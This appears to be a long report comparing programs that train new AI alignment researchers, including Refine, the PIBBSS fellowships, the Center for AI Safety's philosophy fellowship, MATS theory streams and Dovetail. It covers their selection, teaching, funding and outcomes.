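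Gietelink Oldenziel struggled instead to get anything written. For the first writing day, he listed all the posts he would never write. On the third, he complained that his inner critic was too loud and that Shimi's voice was powerful too, which left him stuck between the two. Shimi had decided to stop evaluating people during the program, but at least one of them evidently still felt judged.

In *Refine what helped me write more* (October 2022), he explained what had changed. He had started writing "shortforms", brief notes with lower expectations, and letting drafts sit for a while. It also helped to start from something he had already ranted about to a friend, and to write with someone who shared his goals and taste. He noticed a big difference between the London office, where many people wanted to read his ideas, and home, where he was the only person interested in alignment. Dictating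 his rants to transcription software failed because the transcripts were too messy to use.

One of his shortforms from that month shows the scale of his ideas. It proposed that some sudden jumps in ability come from small improvements in reliability. If a task has 100 steps and fails when any step fails, a system that gets each step right 95 percent of the time finishes the task less than 1 percent of the time. At 99 percent per step it finishes about 37 percent of the time, and at 99.9 percent about 90 percent. Slight improvements at each step can therefore look like a sudden jump to someone who looks only at the whole task. This is a useful conceptual point, but it fits in a paragraph and is far from a research agenda.

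LessWrong, which also carries Alignment Forum posts, lists 26 posts by participants on its *Refine* page, dated August to early November 2022. Bricman wrote nine, Chin seven, Leake six, Gietelink Oldenziel three and Linsefors one. Ten show no comments, including six of Bricman's, some of them long and technical. Linsefors's short post on how she thinks about alignment got eleven. So public writing helped Bricman least, even though Bricman posted the most. It only partly made up for the lack of feedback that Shimi had complained about, and the useful criticism came mainly from people in the building.

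### None out of five

Shimi's retrospective, which Conjecture published on 24 November 2022, judged the program by its original purpose, to create researchers with radically different agendas of their own. He counted the five outcomes without attaching names to them:

- Two participants were pursuing their own research bets, but these were fairly close to established approaches.
- One was still working out a bet.
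- One had found a neglected opportunity in field-building, meaning work that helps other people enter or do research.
- One felt they needed to learn more before working directly on alignment.

He scored Refine 0 out of 5 by that measure and said the pilot had failed. Few organizers in this field have set such a specific standard and reported so plainly that they missed it.

Shimi was much happier with the program's other results. Participants had become more productive, some at writing and others at developing ideas, and had met many researchers. In the exit survey, all five said they would highly recommend Refine and that it had been more useful than what they would have done otherwise. Several alignment researchers told him that participants had a deep understanding of the problem by the end. He expected most of the five, perhaps all, to make relevant contributions to the field.

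The survey is weak evidence about research skill. The five respondents had been paid, housed and listened to for three months, they were answering questions from the person who had arranged it, and they could only guess what they would have done otherwise. The researchers' comments are stronger evidence, because those researchers knew what understanding the problem looks like. But Conjecture also mentions that some of the feedback was negative and that some participants had already been working in alignment. Praise for someone who arrived after years of thinking is weak evidence that three months of teaching helped. Shimi argued that praise is strong evidence in a field as negative as this one, but his argument would be more convincing if he had reported how many researchers praised the participants, how many did not, and which participants they meant.

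### What Shimi thought went wrong

He blamed what he called a "lack of optimization", and found it at three stages.

He had advertised Refine on websites, Slack groups and Discord servers used by effective altruists, who try to work out how to do the most good, and by rationalists, who are interested in reasoning well and have long discussed AI risk. The people who responded were therefore alike in many ways, and he had no chance of getting a linguist or a sociologist. Nobody in the cohort was British or American, which was unusual, but they could still have read the same forums. Even Chin, whose profession was far removed from alignment, had come to the field through the standard books and course.

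Shimi also concluded that a program meant to produce independent researchers in three months has to select strictly for four traits. Applicants must want to work on conceptual alignment as soon as possible, be able to bear the emotional and financial strain of independent research, come up with their own ideas, and be able to make mistakes and change their minds. He thought most of the five participants did well on most of these, but each had at least one to improve.

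This part of the diagnosis is hard to test, because Shimi drew up the list after seeing the results and didn't say who lacked what. It also conflicts with the previous point. A linguist who has never heard of alignment is unlikely to be impatient to work on it full time, and someone that impatient has probably spent years on the forums where Shimi advertised. A program could look for both, but it would need to give outsiders time to become interested.

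The last failure was in the teaching. Shimi thought participants did end up with a detailed model of the alignment problem, understanding how the parts fit together and what would follow from changing one, but that they got it too late. Until then, he had to spend much of each conversation translating a participant's idea into a form that bore on alignment. If they had started with the model, that time could have gone into improving the idea. If he ran the program again, he would begin with explicit exercises, attempts to find holes in existing models, and a fast tour of current research.

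Shimi's earlier plans help explain the delay. When he announced Refine in April, he planned to spend the whole first month on models of alignment and the assumptions behind each existing approach. By July he had cut the introductory phase to two weeks and shifted its emphasis towards the philosophy of science. Participants seem to have started on their own ideas after only one week, since Shimi described the days before the second writing day as their first week of research. He had good reason to hurry because time was so short, but he later wished he had done more of what he had cut.

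It isn't clear that restoring the early tour of current research would have produced more original agendas. Refine was supposed to keep participants from learning the field's assumptions too early, and the tour would have taught them those assumptions. Having participants look for holes in each approach might have reduced this effect, since people are less likely to adopt a view they have just attacked. Still, knowing the field well makes it harder to think differently from it, even though it helps participants do relevant work. Shimi never ran a version with the tour because he decided that his own research was a better use of his time.

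### Was the target fair?

Another researcher, who had discussed the program with Shimi, later wrote that Shimi had judged it too harshly. The researcher argued that even if an organizer does everything right, very few participants will find a truly new direction, and the most common success will be a variation on an existing approach. By that standard, the two participants with their own research bets were successes.

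A second person in the exchange suggested judging people by whether they were on their way to a promising new direction. Established researchers would look for signs such as resourcefulness, willingness to face the hard parts of the problem, and the ability to produce ideas freely and discard the bad ones. An organizer could observe these signs after three months, when there is usually no finished agenda to judge. But established researchers would have to recognize promise in work unlike their own, and, as in MIRI's hiring, they may favor people who share their assumptions.

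Both researchers agreed that three months was too short. The first warned that a capable person who spends a year in a longer program gives up a year of working some other way, so the organizer has to be confident that the program isn't holding them back. The second thought this was manageable and that a longer attempt would be worth running for the information alone.

The argument about time is strong, because the researchers whom Shimi held up as models had developed their agendas over years, and he had said that such work may look like failure for a long time. A score taken a few weeks after the program ended could show that nobody had an original agenda yet, but not that nobody would develop one later.

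### What Leake and Bricman did next

Leake went furthest towards an agenda of her own. In spring 2023, about half a year after Refine, she announced Orthogonal, a European nonprofit for agent foundations research. She describes herself as its co-founder and head of research. Writing as carado (2023), she divided the work into two parts in *Orthogonal's Formal-Goal Alignment theory of change*. Researchers would first define a mathematical goal that would make the world turn out well if a powerful system pursued it. They would then design an AI that takes such a goal and returns actions that pursue it. Her best candidate for the goal was QACI, short for question-answer counterfactual interval.

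She argued for starting with a plausible story in which humanity survives and working backwards to the research it requires. By then she had a grant from the Long-Term Future Fund and several researchers who intended to work full time. She also hoped to run a fellowship, in which she, a Refine participant, would have trained others.

Whether this counts as radically different depends on who is judging. Leake said that Orthogonal largely shared MIRI's view of AI risk, and agent foundations was MIRI's field. One reader dismissed the organization for that reason, expecting it to get stuck where MIRI had. After reading the main posts, he or she still gave it a low chance of making a difference but thought its ideas were distinctive enough to be worth pursuing, and donated $15,000. Another reader was sad to see so few comments on Orthogonal's work and guessed that people felt they needed to master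 the technical content before replying. Leake had an organization and funding for her agenda but still got too little of the criticism that Refine had tried to provide.

It is also uncertain how much of the agenda came from Refine. Leake published two posts on "goal-programs" on the first writing day, after one week in the program, so she probably brought the general direction with her. Refine gave her three months to develop it, during which she also wrote about an alignment proposal by Kosoy, one of the researchers who had agreed to assess the cohort.

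Bricman spent most of his time at Refine on a series called "hypothesis subspace", which he described as a "living collection of proposals". He credited conversations with Gietelink Oldenziel and Paul Colognese for inspiring one of its posts, so participants were getting ideas from one another as well as from Shimi. He later worked with others on *Elements of Computational Philosophy*, a project to turn basic philosophical notions into something researchers can use. Its first volume is about truth and the search for it. The project is conceptual work in the sense Shimi cared about, and it draws on philosophy, a discipline few alignment researchers come from, but it was designed for use with present-day AI systems.

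## Recruiting trained scholars from other disciplines: PIBBSS and the philosophy fellowship

Refine advertised to people who were already reading about AI risk. PIBBSS, whose first summer fellowship began about two months before Refine, instead sought scholars who had already learned to do research in fields such as neuroscience, evolutionary biology, physics, economics or philosophy. Its organizers planned to teach them the alignment problem.

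### The case for importing researchers

In 2022 no AI system outperformed people at most tasks, so researchers couldn't study one. But other systems, such as brains, ant colonies and markets, also pursue goals, adapt and coordinate, and whole disciplines study them. PIBBSS thought alignment researchers could use knowledge from those disciplines, as long as they kept watching for ways natural systems differ from AI systems. The organizers wanted a specific reason to expect that a given field would help with a given question.

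Matthew Lutz's project from the second summer is an example of what they had in mind. Lutz had studied the collective behavior of predatory army ants, whose colonies do things that no single ant can do. He asked whether a group of language models might similarly develop abilities that a single, more powerful model lacks, and he ran experiments to look for them. Someone who tests one model at a time could easily overlook that question. The comparison could also mislead, because natural selection shaped ants to work together and nothing similar has happened to copies of a language model. A fellow who knows ants well and a mentor who knows AI well are more likely to notice where the comparison fails.

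This arrangement reduces one of Shimi's worries, that newcomers absorb their mentors' assumptions along with the vocabulary. A biologist with ten years of training arrives with assumptions of her own, and the mentor is supposed to learn from her too. But it also creates a new problem, because people with careers in other fields can return to them. Before the first run, PIBBSS wondered whether they would be less likely than others to commit to alignment in the long term.

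### From the reading group to the closing talks

For the 2022 fellowship, PIBBSS received 121 applications, gave work tasks to about 60 applicants and interviewed about 40. Of the 20 who became fellows, about five came from philosophy, four from physics and complex systems, and four from the brain sciences. The rest were biologists, economists, a chemist and a computational social scientist. Six had barely encountered the topic of AI risk before, ten had heard of it but didn't know the technical discussion, and four knew the technical discussion.

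Most of the teaching came early. Before the fellowship started, the fellows spent six weeks in a reading group on AI risk. They then met for a retreat near Oxford, which included introductory lectures on information theory and on reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards. Other talks covered instrumental convergence, the idea that agents with very different goals would often seek the same means, such as resources or power. There were also sessions on how to reason about AI systems that don't exist yet and how to tell a good analogy from a bad one.

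The fellows then had twelve weeks to work on a project with their mentor. They got $3,000 a month, weekly check-ins, a talk by a visiting speaker about every two weeks, and the option to work from a shared office in Prague. A few weeks before the end, they met again near Prague to present their work and get feedback. They also practiced double crux, the technique for locating disagreements that CFAR taught at AIRCS. One question they used it on was whether mental representations play a fundamentally different role in human thinking than in whatever cognition a single cell has.

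PIBBSS has kept this sequence but brought the fellows together for longer each year. In 2023 they worked remotely for the first half of the program, then lived and worked together in Prague for six weeks, and ended with a public symposium. In 2024 they spent all three months at LISA, a shared office for AI safety researchers in London.

### What the organizers and mentors reported in 2022

The organizers judged that at least 6 to 10 of the 20 fellows had made interesting progress on promising research, and that at least 11 to 15 had gained significant exposure to AI risk and alignment. They also believed the fellowship had made a significant difference to 12 fellows, compared with what those fellows would have done without it.

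These are the organizers' own estimates. The claim about the 12 is plausible because, as PIBBSS also argued, most of the cohort had known little about alignment and probably wouldn't have spent that summer on it. But it mostly shows that the program introduced people to the subject. A neuroscientist can learn what alignment researchers worry about, and even change her research topic as a result, without getting better at conceptual research. PIBBSS reported that some fellows had changed direction or taken new jobs, but said it was largely too early to tell how long these changes would last.

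Ten of the 14 mentors answered a survey. Six said the fellowship had been a better use of their time than what they would otherwise have done, two said it had been equally good, and two said it had been worse. The mentors valued new perspectives on their own research, contact with possible collaborators, and the work they produced with their fellows. Because they were experienced alignment researchers, the fact that most found the time well spent is good evidence that the fellows had something to offer. It is weaker evidence that the fellows learned much, since a mentor can benefit from what a fellow already knows.

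PIBBSS found that newcomers from distant fields learned the basics of AI risk better than it had expected. The few fellows with little research experience struggled more and needed more structure than the program gave them. This fits the fellowship's premise that people can pick up the alignment problem fairly quickly but can't learn to do research in a summer.

### Where outside knowledge transferred and where it didn't

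PIBBSS sorted the 2022 projects by the part of alignment they were meant to help. Several of the numbers are approximate.

| Area | Fellows | Projects |
|---|---|---|
| Agent foundations | 5 | 4 |
| Alignment of complex systems, such as markets or groups of agents | 4 | 3 |
| Digital minds and brain-inspired alignment | 2 | 2 |
| Foundations of prosaic alignment | 5 | 5 |
| Ethics of machine learning | 2 | 2 |
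| Experimental and applied prosaic alignment | 2 | 2 |

The first three areas are the most theoretical, and PIBBSS thought they had produced valuable progress most consistently, although only about half of their projects gained real momentum. It attributed the progress to how closely the questions resembled ones the fellows already knew. A philosopher working on decision theory and an agent foundations researcher both ask what a rational agent would do, and they use many of the same terms. The program therefore mostly just had to steer fellows towards the questions in their own field that mattered most for alignment.

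Projects on the foundations of prosaic alignment varied more, and mentors were less excited about them. Suppose an evolutionary biologist wants to use her field to explain what goals a neural network acquires in training. Both evolution and training change a system step by step according to how well it does. But to draw conclusions from that similarity, she first has to decide what in the network corresponds to a gene, an organism or a generation, and there may be no good answer. PIBBSS concluded that such projects needed almost entirely new concepts. The projects that did well were mostly by fellows who already knew some machine learning, though there were only five projects in all. PIBBSS partly blamed its own teaching, which hadn't given the other fellows enough background in machine learning. It planned to add lessons on learning algorithms and on interpretability, the study of what happens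 inside a trained network, and to favor applicants with some machine learning experience for these projects.

So conceptual work was easier to bring in from other disciplines than work on current AI methods, at least at first. PIBBSS also acknowledged that clearer concepts of agency or goals help with safety only indirectly, if they let researchers predict how AI systems will behave or better specify what those systems should do. Prosaic projects are harder to start but closer to producing a usable method.

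### Too little to read

PIBBSS thought its biggest failure in 2022 was that research progress didn't lead to enough work that other people could read. Academic careers led some fellows to aim for papers over forum posts, and limited how much time some could give to the program. When a reader asked why PIBBSS hadn't linked to the projects it praised, an organizer answered that many were still unpublished. Some fellows wanted to develop their work further, some had sent manuscripts to journals, and some projects were mainly meant to inform the mentor's own research. In some cases, people worried that publishing might be harmful.

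These explanations are reasonable, but because the work wasn't published early, outsiders couldn't check the estimate of 6 to 10 good projects, and the fellows could get criticism only from their mentors and each other. Publishing early might have brought them useful criticism from others, though Refine held public writing days from its second week that summer, and several of its participants' posts got no comments.

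In 2023, PIBBSS changed its program to require three reports from fellows, at the start, middle and end, according to its organizers, Nora Ammann and Dušan Nešić (Nora and Dusan 2024). The reports covered the fellows' goals, their plans and how the work was supposed to reduce risk. They also included a "pre-mortem", in which fellows imagined that their project had failed and tried to explain why. The closing symposium gave fellows another deadline and an audience of about 170 people. One of the 18 fellows submitted no written work.

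Nora and Dusan were much more excited about the research that year, and thought the reports had helped. But fellows also had about three more years of research experience on average than in 2022, and the typical fellow was near the end of a doctorate or was a postdoc. More experienced people usually finish more, so it isn't possible to say how much of the improvement came from better admissions and how much from the new structure.

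The mentors' comments raise the same question. One said the project had gone about as well as they could have hoped, "with very little effort from me in terms of guidance". Another mostly listened to what the fellow had found that week and encouraged him to continue. A third learned a theorem from a fellow. It links dynamic consistency in agents (roughly, sticking to one's earlier plans when the time comes to carry them out) with a weak form of reflective stability (having no wish to change how one makes decisions). The organizers picked these quotations and gave no totals from the survey, so we can't infer much about the average fellow from them. They do show that at least some fellows arrived able to do theoretical research and needed little more than a topic and someone to discuss it with.

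There were 11 mentors that year, some with two fellows, and a handful of fellows worked without a mentor. Nora and Dusan allowed this only when they liked the proposed research and had good evidence that the person could work independently, and they thought it had gone well. A program that admits experienced researchers can therefore depend less on scarce mentors, which would be harder for a program that takes beginners.

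### Where the social scientists were

PIBBSS had also hoped to recruit scholars of law, politics and institutions, since aligning AI systems may require some of what people know about constraining powerful organizations. It attracted few of them in 2022 and considered this a missed opportunity. In 2023 most projects were again about natural systems. Nora and Dusan wrote that this was because the program had gained more traction with people in fields such as neuroscience and evolutionary theory.

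Gabriel Weil, an assistant professor of law, was an exception, and his work became one of the program's best-known successes. He studied how liability could make AI developers take catastrophic risks seriously. Ordinary damages don't cover the worst cases, because nobody could sue after a disaster that killed everyone, and no insurer could pay for it. Weil proposed that when an AI system causes a smaller harm that could easily have been far worse, courts should add punitive damages to reflect the larger risk. Suppose a system causes $1 million of damage in a way that had a one in 10,000 chance of causing $1 trillion instead. The expected cost of the larger disaster is $100 million, so a developer who pays only for the actual damage pays for only a small fraction of the risk.

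This is more governance than alignment research, and Weil clearly drew heavily on his legal training. But he needed to understand the risk before he could see what was missing from the law. He says on PrincInt's home page, *Connecting scientists*, that the fellowship gave him his start in AI safety. The same page quotes Jan Kirchner, who moved from neuroscience into alignment and now works at Anthropic, and Daniel Herrmann, a 2022 fellow who became an assistant professor of philosophy. Organizations naturally put their successes on their home pages, so these cases don't show how common such outcomes are.

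### Towards present-day models

The third fellowship, in 2024, had 12 fellows, one of them part-time and another a journalist preparing to write about AI safety. PIBBSS reported that the fellows were again more senior and that their projects were closer to publication and dealt more with current machine learning.

In 2023, about six of the 18 fellows worked mainly on language models or on how models learn from data. Others studied topics such as what life and agency are, or how an agent might change its own goals. Martín Soto worked on updateless decision theory, in which an agent follows the policy that looked best before it learned certain facts, even if another action looks better afterwards. He looked for an algorithm that would do this for logical facts as well as observations, and found one with many of the properties he wanted but without some important ones.

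In 2024 about eight of the 12 fellows worked on language models or learning. Matthew Clarke, who came from biomedical research, studied sparse autoencoders, a tool that breaks down a network's internal activity into simpler parts called features. Features would be easier to interpret if each one turned on independently of the others, but Clarke found that they didn't, and that some appeared together far more often than others. A mentor described one of that summer's advances in interpretability as "a 70th percentile paper in mech interp" (mechanistic interpretability, the study of how networks work internally). This is moderate praise, but it is more informative than most testimonials because it includes a basis for comparison.

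A project about current systems can still be theoretical. Yevgeny Liokumovich, an assistant professor at the University of Toronto, worked on singular learning theory, which applies to models such as neural networks, where many different settings of the parameters can produce the same behavior. A central quantity in the theory is the free energy F, which measures how well a model accounts for n data points, with lower values being better. For large n it is approximately

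F ≈ nL + λ log n

where L is the model's average error at its best setting and λ measures its effective complexity. In a conventional statistical model with d parameters, λ is d/2, but in a singular model it can be much smaller. If two models fit equally well and have λ = 5 and λ = 10, then with a million data points the simpler one is ahead by 5 × log(1,000,000), or about 69. Liokumovich derived terms that this approximation leaves out, including the constant one. The constant doesn't grow with the data, so it matters most when there is little data or when two models are otherwise nearly tied.

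Euan McLean also worked on language models, but on a philosophical question. He developed a framework for looking for consciousness in them and proposed experiments to test whether a model can monitor its own thinking. Some projects were still purely conceptual. Mateusz Bagiński, who founded AFFINE two years later, investigated the basic concepts behind goal-directed thought.

This change worried at least one supporter, Ryan Kidd of MATS, who gave PIBBSS $25,000. In *Why I funded PIBBSS*, he said he valued it as a place for basic research that might be critical if alignment is harder than he expected, and he thought large funders had been moving away from such work. He feared that PIBBSS was turning towards mainstream interpretability and urged it to remain a home for "weird ideas". His point is persuasive because other programs already train people for mainstream interpretability, whereas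 few would take an expert on army ants. But PIBBSS also had a reason to work harder at connecting outside knowledge to current methods, since its 2022 fellows had struggled most with that. The organizers seem to have shared some of Kidd's concern, because after the 2024 run they said they wanted a better balance between technical and theoretical work in future cohorts.

Mentors were mostly satisfied in 2024. PIBBSS reported that six of eight rated the outcome at 7 out of 10 or higher, and eight of nine said they were at least somewhat likely to mentor again. The 2022 survey asked mentors about their use of time instead, so the outcome ratings can't show whether the program had improved since then. PIBBSS also wanted to provide more technical support for experiments and more help after the fellowship ended, among other improvements. It had cut the closing retreat to save money, but missed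 having a clear ending.

Kidd also wrote about how long it takes to train "connectors", people who link theory with experiments and sometimes start new lines of research. He saw little demand for them on the AI safety job market, but he thought that the few who succeed can greatly influence the field, and that they often take years to develop. He considered 12 to 24 months ideal for a program that trains them, far longer than a summer. PIBBSS had begun hosting full-time research affiliates in January 2024, which gave some people longer to develop their work, but PrincInt's *Affiliate Program* page has since stated that it isn't actively enrolling new ones.

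### The 2025 and 2026 fellowships

PIBBSS planned its fourth summer fellowship for June to September 2025. It added a track for research on cooperation in AI systems and named Abram Demski and John Wentworth among its past mentors. In April 2025, Open Philanthropy, a major funder of AI safety work, recommended three grants for the fellowship totaling $1,686,290, according to Good Ventures' *PIBBSS — AI Safety Summer Fellowship (2025)*.

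In 2026 the organization, by then renamed Principles of Intelligence, held the summer fellowship in London and raised the stipend to $4,000 a month. Besides its shorter residency with Iliad, it was recruiting for two-year research posts on the mathematics of interpretability at the Fields Institute, a mathematics center in Toronto. These posts give a mathematician much more time than a summer does, but cover a narrower range of questions than the fellowship did in 2022.

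The first winter fellowship is scheduled for Cape Town, South Africa, from November 2026 to February 2027, with about 20 fellows. PIBBSS offers $3,000 a month, housing and a return flight, and has brought back the closing retreat. Applicants don't need a project, since they develop a proposal and find a mentor during three rounds of interviews. The list of suitable fields now includes linguistics, media studies and the humanities in general, as well as political theory, so PIBBSS is still trying to reach the kinds of scholars it had trouble attracting in 2022.

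There is less public evidence on how fellows did in these later years. PIBBSS says its 73 or more alumni moved on to jobs in universities, governments and AI safety labs, or to independent work. About 50 people took part in the first three summers, and another cohort of 20 or so would bring the total to around 70. The figure therefore seems to count almost everyone who had finished the program, including people who returned to their previous academic careers, so it doesn't measure how many people moved into alignment.

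### A fellowship for philosophers

The Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco nonprofit founded by the machine learning researcher Dan Hendrycks, ran a narrower fellowship in 2023, only for philosophers. In *About Us*, the Center argued that the concepts of AI safety were still vague, as in most young fields, and that philosophers are particularly good at making vague concepts precise. On this view, conceptual alignment research requires the method philosophers already use, so they don't need to import any findings from their own field.

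The Center's job advertisement, *Research Fellow*, announced eight places from January to August. *Announcing a philosophy fellowship for AI safety* (Edson, Zhang and Hendrycks, 2022) offered each fellow a $60,000 grant and help with housing. In the end, about a dozen philosophers took part for seven months, according to the Center for AI Safety (2023). They ranged from doctoral students to professors. Guest speakers included the philosophers Hilary Greaves and L.A. Paul and the machine learning researchers Jacob Steinhardt and Rohin Shah.

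The fellows wrote 21 papers and started two books and three workshops at philosophy conferences. They also set up a special issue of the journal *Philosophical Studies* on AI safety, which received more than 30 submissions. The special issue may matter as much as the papers, because academic philosophers need publications in good journals, and it lets other philosophers work on AI safety without harming their careers. The Center used academic incentives, which PIBBSS had seen mainly as an obstacle, to draw philosophers to the field.

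About halfway through, it also got the fellows to post drafts for criticism on the Alignment Forum, which the Center collected as *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship Midpoint Deliverables*. One was an excerpt from a longer paper by William D'Alessandro (2023), *Is Deontological AI Safe?*, on whether it would be safe to build AI systems that follow moral rules. The fellows could still send their papers to journals afterward.

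Elliott Thornley's *There Are No Coherence Theorems* is a good example of what a philosopher could contribute. Many alignment researchers had argued that a highly capable agent will act as if it maximizes expected utility, that is, as if it gives every outcome a value, weights each value by the outcome's probability, and picks the action with the highest total. They reasoned that any other agent could be led, one choice at a time, into a result it likes less than another it could have had.

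Suppose an agent has no preference between a vacation and a laptop, even if a dollar is added to the vacation, but prefers the vacation with the dollar to the vacation alone. If it starts with the vacation and the dollar, it may be willing to swap them for the laptop, then swap the laptop for the vacation alone, losing a dollar for nothing. Thornley pointed out that the agent can avoid this by never choosing an option that is worse than one it has already turned down. It would then refuse the second swap, without having to give every outcome a value. He concluded that there is no theorem of the kind researchers had been citing.

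This is clearly conceptual research, and it corrected an argument that the field had relied on. But the draft appeared on 20 February 2023, within two months of the fellowship's start, so Thornley must have brought nearly all of the skill with him. The fellowship could give him time, a topic and readers. In October he published a draft on the related problem of designing a useful agent that neither resists being switched off nor tries to cause it.

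Other fellows also questioned the field's standard views. J. Dmitri Gallow examined whether agents with almost any goal would have reason to seek power, and Simon Goldstein and Cameron Kirk-Giannini argued that AI agents built around language models reduce the risk of existential catastrophe. This is the kind of independence Shimi had wanted from newcomers. Neither this nor the number of papers shows that their arguments are right.

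The fellowship was fairly expensive. Open Philanthropy recommended a grant of $1,433,000, part of which went to a workshop and competition prizes, according to Good Ventures' *Center for AI Safety — Philosophy Fellowship and NeurIPS Prizes* page. The grant therefore comes to at most about $120,000 per philosopher. The Center got people who could publish professional philosophy within months, and universities had already paid for years of their training.

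The fellows' next steps are harder to trace because many of them already had academic jobs. Kirk-Giannini was an assistant professor at Rutgers University–Newark, Goldstein was an associate professor in Australia, and D'Alessandro was a postdoctoral researcher in Munich. Work on AI safety continued after August 2023. The Center for AI Safety's *CAIS Philosophy Fellowship 2023* page lists a paper by Jacqueline Harding that autumn on what it means for a language model to represent something, and a workshop on testing AI systems planned for March 2024 at the University of Hong Kong. Thornley later supervised others, leading a project in spring 2025 in FIG's *AI Philosophy* program, where postgraduate students spend five to ten hours a week on philosophical questions in AI safety.

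## Apprenticeship with a theorist: theory streams in fellowships

PIBBSS and the Center for AI Safety mostly chose people who could already do research in another field. MATS, which pairs newcomers with established researchers, also admits people much earlier in their careers. A few of its mentors are theorists, and a newcomer who joins one of their streams usually spends about three months on a question close to the mentor's own. Shimi designed Refine to avoid this kind of "accelerated PhD".

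### How a stream works

MATS chooses its mentors first and then lets them choose the participants. After the winter 2023–24 program, MATS explained that it considers mentors the best judges of who can contribute to their projects. Many mentors set applicants a demanding task, which for a theorist may be a set of math problems. One applicant commented on Vanessa Kosoy's post *Agent Foundations track in MATS* (2023) that two of her problems seemed to need only tedious proofs. The applicant had not yet found a way to solve another, and wondered what skill she was testing.

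That winter, mentors accepted 15 percent of 429 applicants, with individual mentors' rates ranging from 2.6 to 33 percent. By summer 2025 the overall rate was 4.3 percent. Applicants now apply first to a broad track, such as theory, and then to individual streams within it. MATS's *Summer 2026* page compares this to applying to PhD supervisors.

Early MATS cohorts began with a training phase. The plan for summer 2022 was four weeks of online reading and discussion about one research agenda, at about ten hours a week, followed by a two-week trial project with a mentor. By winter 2023–24, MATS had replaced the training phase with discussions during the main program. One mentor, the interpretability researcher Neel Nanda, kept a month of training for his own stream and also used it to select participants, with only 10 of 30 going on to the research phase.

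The research phase now lasts 10 to 12 weeks. Participants meet their mentor for at least an hour a week, write a research plan about halfway through, and present their work at a closing symposium. They can then apply to continue for another 6 to 12 months. MATS has recently accepted about 80 percent of these applicants. In 2024 it accepted 36 of 50, according to the *MATS Spring 2024 Extension Retrospective*.

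Most participants also meet weekly with a research manager, a staff member who helps with planning and obstacles. MATS wanted to separate support from evaluation, so that participants could get help with problems they wouldn't take to their mentor. This partly addresses the difficulty Arthur had at AIRCS, where the same people taught him and decided whether to hire him.

The program was less like an apprenticeship in its 2021–22 pilot, which one participant remembered as more open-ended than later cohorts and more focused on diversity. The participant found this helpful but didn't know whether the organizers had intended it.

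### Wentworth's stream: general research habits

John Wentworth, one of the theorists Shimi held up as a model, used the training phase to teach habits that could help with almost any research agenda. In late 2022 his participants met online four days a week for six weeks, usually for about an hour. After an introductory week, they spent one week each on experiments, writing, theory and strategy, and the last week on their own plans. The exercises included finding flaws in alignment proposals and turning intuitive concepts into mathematical definitions.

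Rohan, a participant, described every session in *Content and Takeaways from SERI MATS Training Program with John Wentworth* so that others could try the exercises. Rohan thought the course had helped with some of the skills, but much of what Rohan reported learning was about remaining gaps. On the first day, participants had to find a disagreement about alignment with each new partner, and Rohan noticed having few views on the subject. Rohan found the experiments too hard to get far with, and never finished a written explanation of a chosen topic. In the last week, Rohan couldn't make a good plan without knowing how to divide the time between learning and research.

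Wentworth agreed that many exercises had needed more time and attention than he gave them. He also said that different exercises work for different people, depending on what they already know. He had run the workshop on forming conjectures before, but it went wrong this time because this cohort needed different help from the earlier participants. A mentor can correct such a mistake only by watching what people do, and he had limited opportunity to do that in an hour a day online with a whole group.

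Thomas Larsen worked with Wentworth in summer 2022 and with Nate Soares of MIRI the following winter. He estimated that MATS had helped him learn alignment more than three times as fast as he would have otherwise. Without it, he would have studied infra-Bayesianism, a theory from Kosoy's agenda, on his own because he liked math. He said he came away with a much deeper view of the problem and could concentrate on what confused him most. Larsen wrote an overview of approaches to AI safety and continued his research at MIRI, then left to found the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy organization. His estimate is only an impression, but his career suggests that he gained a view of the whole field, which Wentworth's broad training was meant to provide.

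### Kosoy's stream: one mathematical agenda

Kosoy brings people into her learning-theoretic agenda. MATS's *Agent Foundations* page described the agenda's aim as a mathematical account of general intelligence and value alignment. The agenda draws on computational learning theory, which studies what one can prove about systems that learn, and algorithmic information theory, which measures how complex something is by the length of the shortest program that produces it.

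Some of her projects are about credal sets. A standard Bayesian agent gives every hypothesis a probability, but the world may be too complicated for any of its hypotheses to be exactly right. A credal set C is a set of probability distributions that the agent doesn't choose between. A cautious agent can pick the policy π whose worst expected utility is highest:

max over π of (min over μ in C of E[U | π, μ])

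Suppose the agent knows only that the chance of rain is between 20 and 60 percent, and someone offers it a bet that wins $10 if it rains and loses $5 if it doesn't. At 60 percent the bet gains $4 on average, but at 20 percent it loses $2, so an agent that judges bets by their worst case declines. One of Kosoy's sample topics is the learnability of decision rules for credal sets, which asks when an agent that follows such a rule can learn to do well.

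Kosoy (2025), in *[Closed] Gauging Interest for a Learning-Theoretic Agenda Mentorship Programme*, set out how she would teach this. She expected most applicants to be doctoral students or postdocs in mathematics or computer science. They didn't need formal credentials, but they had to have proved original theorems. Each participant would choose a project from her list, typically an existing idea in the agenda, and write a more detailed or rigorous explanation of it than any yet published. They might also prove some basic results that later work would need.

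This is good training in theoretical research, since making a loose idea precise is much of what a theorist does. But Kosoy has already done the conceptual work of deciding which ideas matter. She wasn't trying to produce people with agendas as distinct as her own, because she believes her agenda is the "last best chance" to solve the technical problem and that other agendas are useful mostly if researchers can combine them with it.

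The stream has had some success by Kosoy's own standard. In 2023 she linked to three pieces of work by participants from her first cohort, in winter 2022, and said the most impressive one was still unpublished. One of those participants had taken a long-term position working on the agenda. This is the kind of outcome she wanted, though she had selected people who were already capable mathematicians.

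Kosoy's attempts to expand were less successful. She had planned an internship in Israel but postponed it indefinitely because of the war. For summer 2025, she planned a three-month program for two to four people, mostly online, with a stipend, weekly video calls and a two-week workshop. Applicants would have to solve several math problems. She reported only modest interest and asked what was holding people back. One reader pointed out that applying would take a lot of time and asked to see the project list first, so she added examples. She couldn't get funding, and the program didn't run.

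In 2026 she joined the PIBBSS summer fellowship as a mentor instead, with nearly the same requirements and the same kind of project. She said exceptional fellows might get a further paid fellowship at CORAL, a group that works on her research agenda, if there was money for it. That would give them time to use what they had spent most of the summer learning.

### Dovetail: three months just to get started

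Alex Altair, a former MATS participant, leads Dovetail, a small agent foundations group. His *Report & retrospective on the Dovetail fellowship* (2025) describes the group's first fellowship. He accepted three of the 14 applicants, then added someone from a project he had led at AI Safety Camp, a part-time research program. He paid the fellows $25 an hour from a $60,000 grant, and by mid-February they had worked about 1,000 hours in total.

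In three months the fellows wrote four posts explaining existing research, two with small original results, and two with ideas they hadn't yet formalized. They wrote no papers, because Altair didn't think their results warranted one. He found that people needed about three months to learn enough to start, as they had at AI Safety Camp, so he extended the fellowship by several months.

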